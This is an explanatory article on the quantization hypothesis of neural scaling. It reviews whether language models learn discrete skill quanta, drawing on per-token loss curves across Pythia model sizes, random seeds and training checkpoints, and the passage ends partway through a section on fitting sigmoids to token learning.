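# Searching for discrete skill quanta inside trained language models

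## What is a skill quantum, and what does the hypothesis predict?

A language model is a neural network trained on next-token prediction, the task of predicting which token (a word or fragment of a word) comes next in a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model learns abilities as different as naming a capital city, closing a bracket and adding two numbers because each helps to predict some tokens in some texts.

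The quantization hypothesis is that a language model's ability consists of a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta (singular: quantum), each of which the model has either learned or not learned. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to reconcile two observations. The average performance of language models improves smoothly and predictably as they grow, yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. If models learn in small discrete pieces, the smooth curve could be the average of a great many small jumps.

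The name alludes to Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. Engineers also use "quantization" to mean storing a model's parameters at low numerical precision, but Michaud (2023) said in a talk on the paper that the two uses are unrelated.

If the hypothesis is true of real models, it would help researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs internally. Michaud and colleagues argue that understanding a network would then reduce to listing its quanta and studying them one at a time.

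### Loss, scaling laws and the Pythia models

Researchers score a prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. The literature on quanta uses both units, sometimes in the same paper, and the choice of unit changes what a threshold means. A loss of 0.1 nats corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct token, and 0.1 bits to about 93%.

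The usual summary of a model is its mean loss over a large sample of text. As models grow, this mean falls roughly as a power law. If N is the number of parameters, then

L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^−α_N

where L∞ is a floor that no model can get below, since no one can predict text perfectly, and α_N is the scaling exponent. The quantity on the left is the reducible loss. On a plot with logarithmic axes it forms a straight line, and the exponent is the steepness of that line. Similar laws hold when the amount of training data or the number of training steps grows and nothing else limits the model. A token loss curve is a much more local measurement. It shows the loss on one particular token in one particular document, plotted against model size or training steps, and most of the search for quanta starts from the gap between curves of that kind and the mean.

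To draw such curves, researchers need models of many sizes that differ in as little else as possible, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at intervals during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models built for this purpose at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models openly. The original family has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained each size twice, once on the Pile (a curated collection of English text) and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, all the models were trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model cannot come from the training data.

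A Pythia training run takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or roughly 300 billion tokens. Its 154 checkpoints are saved at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Late checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a skill that formed gradually over a few hundred steps would still look like a jump. The sizes in the model names include all parameters, even those that convert tokens into vectors and back. Without these, the 70M model has 18.9 million parameters and the 6.9B model has 6.4 billion, which is why the same small model appears in the literature as both "70M" and "19m".

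There was originally only one training run for each size and dataset, so a sudden drop in a curve could have been an accident of the random starting point. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five of the smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. They varied both the initial parameters and the composition of the batches, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. They stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost.

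### What the hypothesis states

Michaud and colleagues break the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many natural prediction problems decompose into a countable set of computations, facts or skills, called quanta, and that a model's performance depends only on which quanta it has learned. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network should learn them in order of usefulness. Making a model larger or training it longer then changes only how far down that order it gets. The third claim is about use frequency, the share of tokens in the training text on which a quantum helps prediction. Use frequencies are said to follow a power law, with a few quanta in constant use and a very long tail of rare ones.

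Michaud and colleagues use "quantum" in two senses. They define it as an "indivisible computational module", which suggests a part of the network. A known candidate is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. But their claim about discreteness concerns the prediction problem, where a quantum is something any good model would have to know. A model could acquire such a skill abruptly without having a separate module for it, and a separate module could also improve gradually. Loss curves mainly provide evidence about skills, while gradients and internal components provide evidence about modules.

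Tokens also differ in how many quanta their prediction depends on. Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum, and polygenic if it depends on more than one. The terms come from genetics, where a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene and a polygenic trait on several. To continue "2, 4, 6," a model may need little more than the skill of extending a number sequence. Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists could draw on grammar, the topic, the speaker's manner and some physics.

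### From use frequencies to a scaling law

The derivation assumes that every token is monogenic, which Michaud and colleagues do not think is true of language but which keeps the arithmetic simple. Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least frequently used, and let p_k be the use frequency of quantum k. The power-law claim then reads

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the Riemann zeta function, is there only to make the frequencies add up to 1. Next, suppose that on the tokens that use a given quantum the average loss is b before the model learns it and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A model that has learned exactly the first n quanta has loss a on the tokens they cover and loss b on all others, so its mean loss is

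L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The reducible loss is thus proportional to the total use frequency of everything the model has not yet learned. Replacing that infinite sum with an integral gives n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)), and therefore

L_n − a ∝ n^−α

The exponent is α rather than α + 1 because summing the tail of a power law lowers its exponent by one. No single quantum improves smoothly in this model. The loss curve looks smooth only because each additional jump is small compared with the remaining loss.

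With α = 1 the frequencies fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the first quantum alone accounts for 61% of all use. A model that has learned it has 39% of its reducible loss left. After 10 quanta 5.8% remains, and after 100 quanta 0.6%. Language models behave nothing like this. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083 on the Pythia models, and with α = 0.083 the picture changes completely:

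| Quanta learned | Reducible loss left, α = 1 | Reducible loss left, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |

Halving the reducible loss now takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. The most common quantum helps on only 8% of tokens, and the thousandth on about one token in 22,000. If language modelling does work this way, it involves an enormous number of skills, nearly all so rare that learning any one barely changes the mean loss. The steps in the mean loss would then be too small to find, so any search would have to start from individual tokens or groups of tokens.

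The assumption that every quantum brings the same gain can be relaxed. Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which the loss before learning is −log p_k, the loss a model would have if it predicted answers only from how common they were. Rare quanta then bring larger gains per use. The loss follows the same power law plus a term with an extra factor of log n, and the total still approaches a power law when n is large.

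### Exponents for parameters, data and training steps

Researchers can't count quanta directly, so they have to restate the result in terms of variables they control. Each restatement requires its own assumption.

To predict how loss scales with parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and its reducible loss falls as N^−α.

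The prediction for data assumes that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains a threshold number τ of examples that use it. A set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Since p_n falls as n^(−(α+1)), the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Loss falls more slowly with data than with model size because each further quantum is rarer than the one before, and collecting τ examples of it takes disproportionately more text.

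The argument for training steps applies to a model that sees fresh data throughout. If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency p_k, then the model learns about S^(1/(α+1)) quanta in S steps. The loss exponent is again α/(α+1).

With α = 1, halving the reducible loss takes twice the parameters or four times the data. With α = 0.083, it takes about 4,200 times the parameters or about 8,500 times the data. These figures come from treating parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, since larger networks learn more from the same text and developers routinely trade model size against data.

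The data exponent is older than the hypothesis. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model that could produce power-law learning curves at all. He noted that ordinary statistical models with a fixed number of parameters have errors that fall as n^−1/2 or n^−1 in the number of examples n, while the measured exponents for neural networks are smaller than one half. His alternative is a learner that does nothing but memorise. Every example consists of one feature out of an infinite list, each feature has a fixed label, and the learner answers correctly if it has met that feature before. It errs only when the next feature is new, so if feature i has probability θ_i the expected error after n examples is the sum over all features of

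θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n

Features with a frequency well above 1/n have almost certainly appeared in training, and much rarer ones seldom appear in the test, so most of the error comes from features with a frequency near 1/n. When the frequencies fall as i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)), with the same exponent as above.

Hutter's learner needs only one example of each feature, while Michaud and colleagues' learner needs τ. Requiring τ examples does not change the exponent, but it makes individual learning curves less noisy. Hutter also modeled only the effect of data, not of network size.

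His paper also shows that the error curve depends on the shape of the distribution. A finite list of equally likely features gives an error that decays exponentially, and frequencies that fall off exponentially give a power law with an exponent of 1, far steeper than researchers usually measure. So within this family of models, a shallow power law in the loss suggests a power law in the frequencies, but the inference is much weaker for other models. *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, a 2025 paper, analyses artificial languages generated by random grammars. The power law in the frequencies of the grammar rules set the exponent of the learning curve in a classification task, but had no effect on it in next-token prediction, where the exponent came from the grammar's hierarchical structure alone. A power-law loss curve is therefore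 poor evidence by itself that a model is learning skills with power-law frequencies.

### A dataset where the mechanism works: multitask sparse parity

To show that neural networks can scale as the derivation describes, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the quanta are known in advance. It extends a standard puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn which positions matter. This is difficult because, if three positions matter, knowing two of them is no better than knowing none, since the third bit flips the answer half the time.

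Multitask sparse parity combines many such puzzles in one dataset. Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each with its own random choice of 3 positions among the same 100 bits, and began each input with 500 control bits that indicate which subtask applies. They drew the subtasks with power-law frequencies and α = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of all examples, while the rarest was about 6,000 times less frequent and appeared about once in each batch of 20,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons.

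The mean loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law, as the width of the network, the amount of data or the number of steps increased. But the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply, at different times and roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency. In a similar experiment with independent parity tasks, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that the transition in the aggregate loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median transition on a single task.

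The exponents fit less well. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, where guessing gives a loss of 1 bit. They found that the time to reach this point grew as p^−0.81 instead of the expected p^−1. Rare subtasks were therefore learned later than common ones, but by less than the theory predicts. Across the 6,000-fold range of frequencies, the learning time grew by a factor of about 1,150. The loss also fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The learning times explain only part of this gap, since putting p^−0.81 into the derivation gives about 0.35. Some of the rest may arise because the theory assumes infinitely many subtasks, while the experiment had only 500, and the loss has to fall more steeply as they run out.

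The parameter exponent was also lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. The data exponent was too high for small α, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to stopping each run when the mean test loss was lowest, before the network had learned every subtask it could. The number of subtasks learned in the full run did grow with the data about as predicted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with different settings of the optimiser Adam, a common algorithm for updating the parameters, and found that the parameter exponent changed with the settings. None of the settings made the exponents for steps and parameters precisely match the exponent of the task distribution.

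The 2023 account assumed abrupt learning without deriving it from how networks train. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives it for a simplified model in which the skills are built in. The strength of each skill is the product of two trainable numbers, which roughly represent two layers of a network. Each number grows faster when the other is larger, so the skill strengthens slowly at first, then quickly, until it reaches full strength and growth stops. The strength of skill k therefore follows an S-shaped curve that depends on time only through p_k multiplied by the number of steps, so every skill follows the same curve, stretched in time in proportion to its rarity.

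Nam and colleagues rigorously derived from this the exponents α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data and time. They also gave an exponent of α/(α+2) for computing power when a developer divides a fixed budget optimally between model size and training time. They compared the model with a real two-layer network on five parity tasks. After they fitted one constant to the learning of a single skill, the model predicted when the other skills would emerge. A quantum's strength rises continuously in this model, so treating it as either learned or not learned is an approximation. It works because the rise is short compared with the wait before it.

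All of this shows that the mechanism can occur when the data has the right structure. Parity tasks are designed to have that structure. They give no credit for partial knowledge, every example depends on one skill, and no skill helps with another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) lists the independence of the subtasks as one of the main limitations of both the task and the associated scaling theory. Language could differ in all these ways, and Michaud was cautious about it from the start, saying in his talk that whether the story describes language modelling was complicated.

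### What should be visible in a real model

If the hypothesis holds for language, the loss curves of individual tokens should look different from the mean curve. On a monogenic token, the loss should stay flat and then drop at the model size or training step at which the model learns the relevant quantum. On a polygenic token, it should fall in several stages. Smooth curves alone can hardly refute the hypothesis, because a token that depends on many quanta would have a curve too smooth to tell apart from gradual learning, and a defender can describe any smooth curve as highly polygenic. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth underlying process, and they call the assumption that everything models learn is discrete probably their riskiest. Abrupt curves would support the hypothesis, provided that they recur when someone trains the same model again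 from a different random seed.

Tokens should also fall into separable groups. If a model uses one module to continue number sequences and another to close quotation marks, then tokens that rely on the first module should share something inside the network that other tokens lack. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in the gradients, which measure how the loss on a token would respond to a small change in each parameter. Tokens that rely on the same module should have similar gradients, so a clustering algorithm should recover the groups without anyone naming the skills beforehand. Polygenic tokens are a problem here too, because a token that uses five quanta does not belong to a single group.

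The sizes of those groups should follow a power law with a slope set by the theory. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that the use frequency of the quantum at rank k falls as k^−1.083. This is the most quantitative of the predictions because it links two independent measurements, the loss of models of different sizes and the sizes of the groups found inside a single model.

Finally, models should learn common skills before rare ones, and the time needed to learn a skill should be roughly inversely proportional to how often it is used. The same order should hold across model sizes, so a larger model should have the quanta of a smaller one plus some rarer ones. Testing this requires an independent estimate of how often a skill helps in the training data, which is easy to get for parity tasks but much harder for language, where a skill may be useful in places that a simple word count would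 miss. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers with such an estimate could forecast which abilities future models will gain.

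## Does loss on single tokens drop abruptly as models get larger?

The most direct way to look for quanta is to compare the losses of small and large models on the same token. Michaud and colleagues did this with seven Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that convert tokens into vectors and back). They ran each model on about 10 million tokens from the test set of the Pile and recorded its loss on each one, which gave them a seven-point loss curve for every token.

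The mean loss fell smoothly as the models grew, except that the largest model did not fit the trend of the other six. The loss curves for individual tokens were far more varied.

### The spread of losses

Tokens with a loss close to zero were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size. But they added almost nothing to the mean loss, which came mostly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, depending on the model. A loss of 5 bits means the model gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 32, and a loss of 10 bits means about 1 in 1,000. One token with a loss of 7 bits adds as much to the mean as 140 tokens with a loss of 0.05 bits.

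The mean is therefore a poor guide to how many skills a model has learned. It also doesn't show where an improvement comes from, since a fall from 7 bits to zero on one token lowers the mean as much as a fall from 7 bits to 6.9 on each of 70 tokens. Some of the high losses will never fall much, because no model can predict, for example, the first name of a character the text has not yet mentioned.

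In multitask sparse parity, a histogram of losses has two peaks, one near 1 bit for the subtasks a network has not learned and one near zero for the rest. Michaud and colleagues found no such pair of peaks in the Pythia losses, and they comment that scaling is much more complicated in real language models than in the toy task. The missing peaks do not refute the hypothesis, because the loss before learning can differ between tokens. A model that lacks the relevant skill might have a loss of 4 bits on a common word and 15 bits on a rare one. Even if each token had only one loss before learning and another after, a histogram over all tokens would blur the two groups together.

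### Abrupt and smooth curves

When Michaud and colleagues inspected a large number of individual curves, they found some tokens on which the loss stayed high up to a certain model size and then dropped. More typically, the loss improved at several sizes. They printed extreme examples of both patterns. The invented losses below, in bits, show the contrast in its simplest form:

| Model | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
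|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Smooth | 7.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Both losses fall by 6.9 bits. If the quantization hypothesis is true, the abrupt curve belongs to a monogenic token, and models learn its one relevant quantum somewhere between 410M and 1B parameters. The smooth curve then belongs to a polygenic token, on which six or more quanta each lower the loss by about a bit. Michaud and colleagues describe a spectrum, with some tokens depending on a few quanta and others on many. Since the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, most tokens would have to be polygenic.

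They reason that if larger models differ from smaller ones only in having more quanta, then when loss on a token falls at several model sizes, several quanta must each help a little. The argument is valid, but it assumes the hypothesis. They acknowledge that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn.

One objection is that calling a smooth curve polygenic rescues the hypothesis after the fact. This objection is especially strong with seven models, because any falling curve through seven points is exactly the sum of six downward steps. Geneticists have a better basis for calling a trait polygenic because they can read the genome separately from the trait and look for the genes involved, whereas researchers studying language models have no comparable list of quanta.

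The polygenic label would mean more if it led to further predictions. A quantum that helps on one polygenic token should also help on others, so tokens that share a skill should show small drops in loss between the same two models. But with only six gaps between the models, many unrelated tokens will improve in the same gap by chance. Each model also has, on average, about 2.6 times as many parameters as the one before it, so even the abrupt curve in the table could hide a gradual decline between 410M and 1B.

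### Whether larger models keep what smaller ones learned

The polygenic reading assumes that larger models add to the skills of smaller ones. Some evidence on this predates the hypothesis. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied six sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All were trained on the same data, 300 billion tokens in total. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8.

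For each token, Xia and colleagues fitted a straight line to the perplexity over the later part of training and grouped the tokens by the line's slope. A significant downward slope meant the model was still learning the token, and a significant upward slope meant the model was forgetting it. If there was no significant slope and the perplexity began and ended within 5% of its average, they called the token stagnated and treated it as already learned.

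Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3B model after 10% of its training had also stagnated in the larger models, but tokens that had stagnated in the 175B model were still improving in the smaller ones. The stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks. When Xia and colleagues plotted the perplexity on a group of tokens against a model's overall perplexity instead of its size, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. They concluded that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order, and larger models get further.

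This is close to what Michaud and colleagues later assumed about the order of quanta. However, the overlapping curves are averages over large groups of tokens, which would be smooth whether or not the units are discrete, so they are not evidence of discreteness. The sorting criteria also captured only about 60% of tokens, excluding those whose perplexity fluctuated too much to show a clear trend.

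The forgotten tokens are harder to reconcile with the simple version of the hypothesis, in which learning another quantum can only help. On tokens that the 1.3B model was forgetting, larger models' perplexity first rose and then fell. Xia and colleagues also generated texts designed to be more probable under the 125M model than under the 30B model. These texts were grammatical but often made little sense. All the models got better at predicting them early in training, but the larger ones later got worse while the smallest did not. A quanta-based account would have to allow that learning a new skill can raise the loss on some tokens, at least for a while.

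### How much two runs of the same model differ

Each point on every Pythia curve comes from a single training run, and Michaud and colleagues warned that the sharp drops could be noise. Giving a small and a large model the same random seed doesn't help, because their initial parameters still aren't meaningfully related.

Van der Wal and colleagues made this variation measurable by adding runs, for a total of ten at each of the smaller sizes. The runs were very alike in most respects, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between runs of the same size. Only two runs stood out, both 410M models whose training loss had spiked.

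The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two runs always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time, so two models with nearly the same score can still differ on more than a third of the questions.

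*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five of the ten runs at each size on 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. For each token, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full probability distributions that two runs assigned to the next token. This divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

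The runs' predictions became more alike in the first few hundred steps, when all of the runs were learning how common each token is, and then diverged sharply as the runs began to use the context. After about step 2,000 the larger models slowly converged again. The smallest models hardly did, and their predictions ended training about as far apart as they had been at initialisation. The loss fell almost throughout, so the runs were all getting better at prediction even while their predictions diverged.

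Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens, they were further apart at the end than at the start. Agreement was strong on tokens with very low final loss, and lower but roughly constant on tokens with final losses from 1 bit to more than 8 bits.

This matters for the token loss curves because the part of a curve where the loss is falling lies in the range where runs differ. The result fits the quantization hypothesis reasonably well, since some runs could learn rare skills at the edge of a model's capacity while others miss them. It fits a smooth account equally well, in which predictions on rare words are noisier because the model was trained on fewer examples of them. The measure used by Fehlauer and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, partly because two runs can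 give the correct token the same probability and still give different probabilities to all the others.

### How selection produces apparent jumps

With this much variation between runs, a search through millions of curves will find sharp drops whether or not models learn in steps. Suppose that model size had no effect on the true loss on any token, and that chance shifted each model's loss on each token by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of half a bit. Ten million curves with seven points each contain 60 million pairs of neighbouring models, and loss would drop by at least 3.5 bits in about 20 of those pairs. With a standard deviation of one bit, it would do so in about 400,000.

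Most of these accidents would be easy to recognise, because the loss would go back up at the next size. Noise alone is much less likely to produce a drop that persists in several larger models. But losses do fall with size, and noise can make a steady decline look like a step. If the loss on a token truly falls by one bit from each model to the next, an unlucky run at one size followed by a lucky run at the next can look like a single large drop.

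In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud selected tokens on which the loss dropped between the 160M and 410M Pythia models, then compared the loss on those tokens across 160M models trained from different seeds. On many of the tokens, the loss depended on the seed, and some 160M models already showed part of the drop that had seemed to come only with the larger model. On other tokens, the drop remained abrupt across all available seeds.

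Selecting tokens with a large drop should produce roughly this partial progress, because it favours tokens on which the original 160M run happened to do badly, and a new run will usually do better on those. The drops between the original two models are therefore exaggerated, though they need not be pure chance. A dramatic curve from one run per size is weak evidence for a discrete skill.

The tokens that stayed abrupt are much better evidence, though they don't quite prove that a 160M model cannot learn the skill. There are only nine 160M runs besides the original. If each had a one-in-five chance of learning the skill, all nine would still fail about 13% of the time, and a large pool of selected tokens would contain many such cases. The extra 160M runs also test only the high loss before the drop. The 410M model's low loss could have been luck, and checking that requires the other 410M runs.

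### A fixed threshold or a changing probability

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested that training several runs at each model size could test whether the mean loss across seeds falls smoothly or whether gradual progress is impossible. The mean alone cannot settle this, because averaging over seeds hides steps just as averaging over tokens does. If half the runs at some size have fully learned a skill and the other half have not learned it at all, the mean loss lies halfway between the two levels. It will fall smoothly as the share of successful runs grows, even though no single run is ever halfway.

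The distribution of losses across runs is the important evidence. If learning is gradual, the losses of different runs at a given size should form one cluster, which moves lower as models grow. If a skill is discrete but whether a run learns it depends on luck, the losses should form two clusters, with more runs in the lower one as models grow.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for two clusters by training far more runs than usual. In one experiment, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that had largely mastered the longer sums and a group that did poorly. As the models grew, the most common outcome jumped from failure to success, while the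 average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

There was also a genuine threshold. Models with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of layers, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, which they interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold there and concluded that smaller models could not learn the skill.

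In a similar task that involved counting, some seeds showed a sharp breakthrough as model size increased and others followed an almost straight line, although the data and training settings were the same. Whether the skill looked abrupt or smooth therefore depended on which runs were plotted.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They replaced the parameters of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each setting. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, nearly all runs of the 0.5B model scored close to zero. At 10% MMLU, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing.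 Above 20% MMLU, every run scored around or above the guessing level. With the 1.5B model, every run already reached that level at 10% MMLU.

The runs also formed separate clusters in their loss on the MMLU questions. This matters because accuracy can exaggerate jumps by counting an answer only if it is entirely right, while loss has no such cut-off. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak, rejected a single peak for the 0.5B model at 10% MMLU (p < 0.001). But the ordinary training loss of the 80 runs had one smooth, nearly symmetric peak, so the clear split on MMLU was not visible in the overall loss.

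These experiments are the best evidence so far that an ability can be all-or-nothing within a single model while its appearance at a given size is probabilistic. However, they cover few tasks, and Zhao and colleagues chose ones where they had reason to expect breakthroughs. The Qwen groups differed largely in whether the model had relearned to answer in the required format, which is a narrower skill than answering exam questions. The experiments also do not show that every model is always in one of two states. In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Three-layer models formed a single cluster at about 70% accuracy. The runs separated only with six layers, when most applied the correct rule every time and some consistently applied a wrong one. Both groups had learned a rule, which is different from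 one group having a quantum that the other lacks.

If the same holds for tokens in ordinary text, a step in a token's loss curve may be a poor guide to the model size at which a skill appears. Suppose each run either learns a skill or doesn't, and the chance of learning it rises evenly from 5% in the smallest of seven models to 95% in the largest. With one run per size, about 41% of the curves will show a single step, with failure at every size below some point and success at every size above it. The step reflects a real difference between models that learned the skill and models that didn't, but its position is mostly luck and would often change in a second set of runs.

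Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, came closest to testing this on single tokens in ordinary language models. They gave short prompts with one correct next token to all ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14M to 410M. One prompt contained a sequence of numbers and then began to repeat it, stopping at the second 8, so the correct next token was 9. They counted a run as successful if 9 was its most likely next token at the end of training. Only some runs succeeded at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at both 160M and 410M.

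This is the pattern that a discrete skill with a changing probability would produce. A researcher with one 70M run and one 160M run could therefore have seen a sharp difference or none, depending on the seed. The prompts were not a random sample of text, so we can't infer from the result what share of ordinary tokens behave this way. Baherwani and colleagues also found that different examples of the same task emerged at slightly different times, so they preferred to test single prompts. If one indivisible skill were responsible for all the examples, we would expect them to emerge together.

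The larger models in their experiments succeeded more often and, on average, learned the repetition task earlier in training. A small model that fails at the final checkpoint may therefore lack the capacity for the skill, or it may have needed more training steps. Curves plotted against size don't separate these two explanations, because every point comes from a final checkpoint.

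## Does loss on single tokens drop abruptly during training?

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of comparing model sizes by following one model through its checkpoints. All the points on the curve then come from the same network, which began with one set of initial parameters and changed a little at every step. A sharp fall between two checkpoints is therefore an improvement in that network rather than a difference between two separately trained ones. The curve also has many more points, since a Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, while Michaud and colleagues had only seven model sizes.

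*Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025) measures how much two models' predictions differ, in bits per byte of text. After step 10,000, checkpoints of Pythia 410M taken 1,000 steps apart differed by about 0.02 to 0.07. Models trained from different seeds differed by around 0.1, and models of different sizes by 0.3 to 2. These are averages over text, so the loss on one token can still change a great deal between neighbouring checkpoints.

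Each training step adjusts the parameters to fit one batch of text, so the loss on any given token fluctuates from checkpoint to checkpoint. Developers usually raise the learning rate, which controls the size of these adjustments, during a warm-up period and often lower it towards the end of the run. Lowering it reduces the fluctuations and tends to reduce the loss, so a late drop on a token may come from the schedule rather than from a new skill. A single run also uses only one random seed, so it can't show whether the same drop would occur with another.

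### Fitting a sigmoid to each token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* that the loss on individual tokens mostly falls in one localised transition, whose timing varies widely between tokens. They also released the loss curves of about one million tokens.

They argue that the mean loss follows a power law because models learn different tokens at different times. They also considered that the training process might produce the power law by itself, or that the loss on each token might fall as a power law.

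In their main run, Wang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token. It had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics, reasoning, books, papers and code. They recorded its loss on a fixed set of validation tokens at successive checkpoints. The learning rate rose over the first 10% of the run and then stayed constant, so a falling learning rate can't explain the drops in loss. The initial rise could still have affected the many tokens that the model learned early.

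To each token's curve they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here a is the position on the axis, such as the training step. The loss starts on a plateau at ℓ_post + Δ and ends on another at ℓ_post. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the transition, and λ is its sharpness. Wang and colleagues allowed Δ to be negative so that the formula could also describe tokens on which the model got worse.

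They compared three runs with different seeds on some representative tokens and found that the loss fell at about the same time and in a similar shape in each. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) had already found that individual tokens often showed sudden rises or falls in loss, and that these were surprisingly consistent across five runs. Checkpoint noise would not repeat between runs, so at least some of the sudden changes are real.

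It is harder to tell how abrupt the typical transition was, because Wang and colleagues do not state the unit of the axis. The median λ over all tokens was 0.313. A sigmoid completes the middle 80% of its fall over about 4.4/λ, which here is 14 units. The typical transition would take 14% of training if one unit were 1% of the run, but only 1.4% if one unit were 0.1%.

The median drop in loss (Δ) was also small, at 0.815. In nats, that means the probability of the correct token rose by a factor of about 2.3, for example from 20% to 45%. Tokens with a negative Δ may have pulled the median down, but a change of this size still looks more like partial improvement than like gaining a skill the model had lacked.

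### Rebuilding the mean curve

The main result concerns how these transitions add up. The rate at which a sigmoid falls is a bump centred on the learning time, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. They sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the average pulse had a similar shape in every group. They then replaced each token's own pulse with one shared average pulse g, which gives

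−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

where L is the mean loss and p(τ) is the distribution of learning times. The formula places a copy of the same bump at each token's learning time and adds them up. The result closely matched the measured rate at which the mean loss fell. The distribution p(τ) was itself roughly a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later on.

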